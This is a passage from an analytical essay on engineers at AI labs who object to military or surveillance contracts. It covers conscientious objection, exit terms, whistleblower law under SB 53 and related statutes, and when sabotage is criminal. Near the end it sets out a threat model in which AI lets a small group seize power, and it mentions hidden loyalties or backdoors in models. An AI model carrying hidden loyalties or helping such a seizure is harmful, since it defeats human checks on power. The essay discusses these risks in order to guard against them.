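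In Italy, where the law has allowed conscientious objection to abortion since 1978, roughly two-thirds of gynaecologists are registered objectors, and some hospitals perform no abortions. If a similar share of a lab's engineers declined to work on a contract, the lab would have to hire others who would or give up the contract. The customer might have to wait, but it would know why and could find another supplier more easily than many patients can find another hospital.

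A lab could also copy the emergency exception. An engineer who has agreed to support a system that soldiers are using shouldn't be able to stop work during an operation, but could ask to leave the project after an orderly handover.

No study seems to have tested whether conscience clauses reduce secret obstruction by doctors and nurses, so the argument for them here rests more on reasoning than on data. Like easy exit, they will probably help people who want no part in the work more than people who want to stop it.

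### Early notice and affordable exit

A right to decline works best if employees know about a contract before the lab commits to it. Telling them early also makes it less likely that an engineer will learn from a newspaper that a year's work has gone into something they consider wrong.

Secrecy limits what a lab can tell its staff, but the lab could still say that it is considering classified surveillance work, without naming the agency, and invite people to opt out. Early notice does give a would-be saboteur more time to prepare. The lab can reduce that risk by deciding before the work starts who will have access to the project, and by continuing to review changes to the general model as strictly as before.

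Some objectors will want to leave the company, not just the project. In the earlier example, making it easier to quit led a saboteur to resign instead. Much of what AI engineers lose by quitting is shares they haven't yet received. Foreign engineers can also lose their right to stay in the country. For example, a worker on a US H-1B visa usually has at most 60 days after a job ends to find another sponsor or make other arrangements.

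A lab could keep a departing objector on the payroll for three months with no access to its systems. The person's shares would continue to vest, and the time limit that visa holders face after leaving a job wouldn't normally start until the employment ended. If the lab offered the same terms to everyone leaving a sensitive post, people would have no reason to fake moral objections.

Leaving is also more attractive if people can speak out afterwards. Until May 2024 OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing equity that had already vested. It dropped the practice after Vox reported it. Such a promise penalises people who object openly but doesn't prevent sabotage, because a saboteur doesn't intend to criticise anyone in public.

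### What whistleblower law protects

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some employees of frontier developers when they report dangers to the state attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company who can investigate. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates on the investigation to the person who made the report, and report to their directors every quarter.

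SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so it may not cover an engineer who fine-tunes a surveillance model. The employee must reasonably believe that the company has broken the act or poses a specific and substantial danger arising from a "catastrophic risk". This means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as an AI-assisted biological attack. The definition excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so the law offers little help to an engineer who thinks a lawful surveillance programme is immoral.

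Other laws cover some of the gaps. California's general whistleblower law protects employees of any company who report what they reasonably believe to be a breach of the law, or who refuse to take part in one. Federal law protects the staff of defence contractors who report illegality, serious waste or abuse of authority in a contract, but it exempts work for intelligence agencies. In May 2025 Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill to protect AI workers who report security weaknesses, breaches of federal law or serious dangers to the public.

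People working for an intelligence agency can report an "urgent concern" to its inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether the report is credible. If it is, the head of the agency must send it to the congressional intelligence committees within seven days. In August 2026 an inspector general found that the National Security Agency's non-disclosure agreements lacked the required statement of whistleblower rights, so a contractor who signed one might wrongly think it forbade a lawful report (Wagner, 2026, *NSA's non-disclosure agreements lack whistleblower-rights provisions*).

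| What the engineer does | Usual position in US law |
|---|---|
| Tells a manager that a contract breaks the law | Protected in California if the belief is reasonable |
| Refuses work that would break the law | Protected in California |
| Refuses lawful work on moral grounds | The lab can usually dismiss the engineer |
| Reports illegality in a Pentagon contract to an inspector general or Congress | Protected, except for some intelligence work |
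| Gives a journalist confidential but unclassified documents | Little protection; dismissal or a lawsuit is possible |
| Gives a journalist classified documents | Possibly a serious crime |
| Secretly makes the model worse | No whistleblower protection; possibly a serious crime |

Whether a disclosure is lawful often depends on who receives it. A federal trade-secrets law protects someone who gives secrets in confidence to an official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected breach of the law, but not someone who gives them to a journalist. Reporting to the right person doesn't make sabotage lawful. Whistleblower laws protect people who pass on information, so an engineer who reports an illegal programme and also damages it can claim protection only for the report.

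Prosecutors using the sabotage statutes would have to prove a link to national defence and a particular state of mind. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers intentional, unauthorised damage to a computer system, including impairing the integrity of data or a program. That seems to fit an engineer who secretly corrupts a model, although an engineer with permission to change the model might argue that the change was authorised. Quietly working slowly or staying silent about a known fault is harder to prosecute, and employers would probably treat most such cases as misconduct.

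### Refusal as a check on power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) gives a reason why the public might want some people to be able to refuse, even though employers usually see refusal as a problem. Anyone trying to seize a country illegally has so far needed soldiers to carry weapons and officials to follow orders, and the attempt fails if enough of them refuse. The paper warns that advanced AI could do much of this work instead, so that a small group would no longer need other people's cooperation.

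A plot that needs fewer people can be much less likely to be exposed. Suppose each person in a plot independently has a 10% chance of refusing and exposing it. The chance that nobody refuses is about 0.5% if the plot needs 50 people, and 59% if AI reduces the number to five. These figures only illustrate the direction of the effect, because real conspirators would choose loyal people and one refusal might encourage others.

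On this argument, engineers at AI labs could become one of the last groups whose cooperation a would-be dictator needs. If a lab made it impossible for them to object, it would remove a safeguard. Labs would also have a reason to tell staff in general terms what their models are for, since people can't refuse to help with something they don't know about.

The reply is that a government chosen by voters and limited by courts should decide how to defend the country, and that a few hundred well-paid, unelected specialists in San Francisco shouldn't be able to overrule it. Pete Hegseth made a similar complaint when he accused Anthropic of wanting a veto over military operations. The objection is strongest when a few people control something the state can't get elsewhere. Engineers can also be wrong about the facts, especially when the work is secret.

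This is a good argument against giving engineers a veto, but not against letting them decline. An elected government can decide to build a surveillance system without being entitled to any particular person's help. If one engineer refuses, it can find another engineer or supplier, and if almost everyone refuses, voters and legislators can see that and decide how to respond. A coup is different, because the people giving the orders have no democratic mandate for an engineer to override.

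Neither argument supports covert sabotage in a dispute over an ordinary government contract. Under the democratic reply, sabotage is wrong because the saboteur secretly overrules an elected government. The argument about coups gives sabotage little more support. It depends on many people being able to refuse, so that no small group can act alone, whereas sabotage secretly gives one person control over what a powerful system does. Davidson and colleagues list hidden loyalties in AI systems among the main ways a coup could succeed, and they want labs to audit their models for such loyalties, which would also mean checking for an objector's backdoor.

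The one exception to this argument is an emergency in which a group is already seizing power by force and has closed the courts and the press. An engineer might then have no open way to resist, and sabotage could be as defensible as René Carmille's delay of the Vichy census. A lab can't make an exception for this in its security rules, because any engineer who felt strongly enough about a contract could claim that the emergency had begun.
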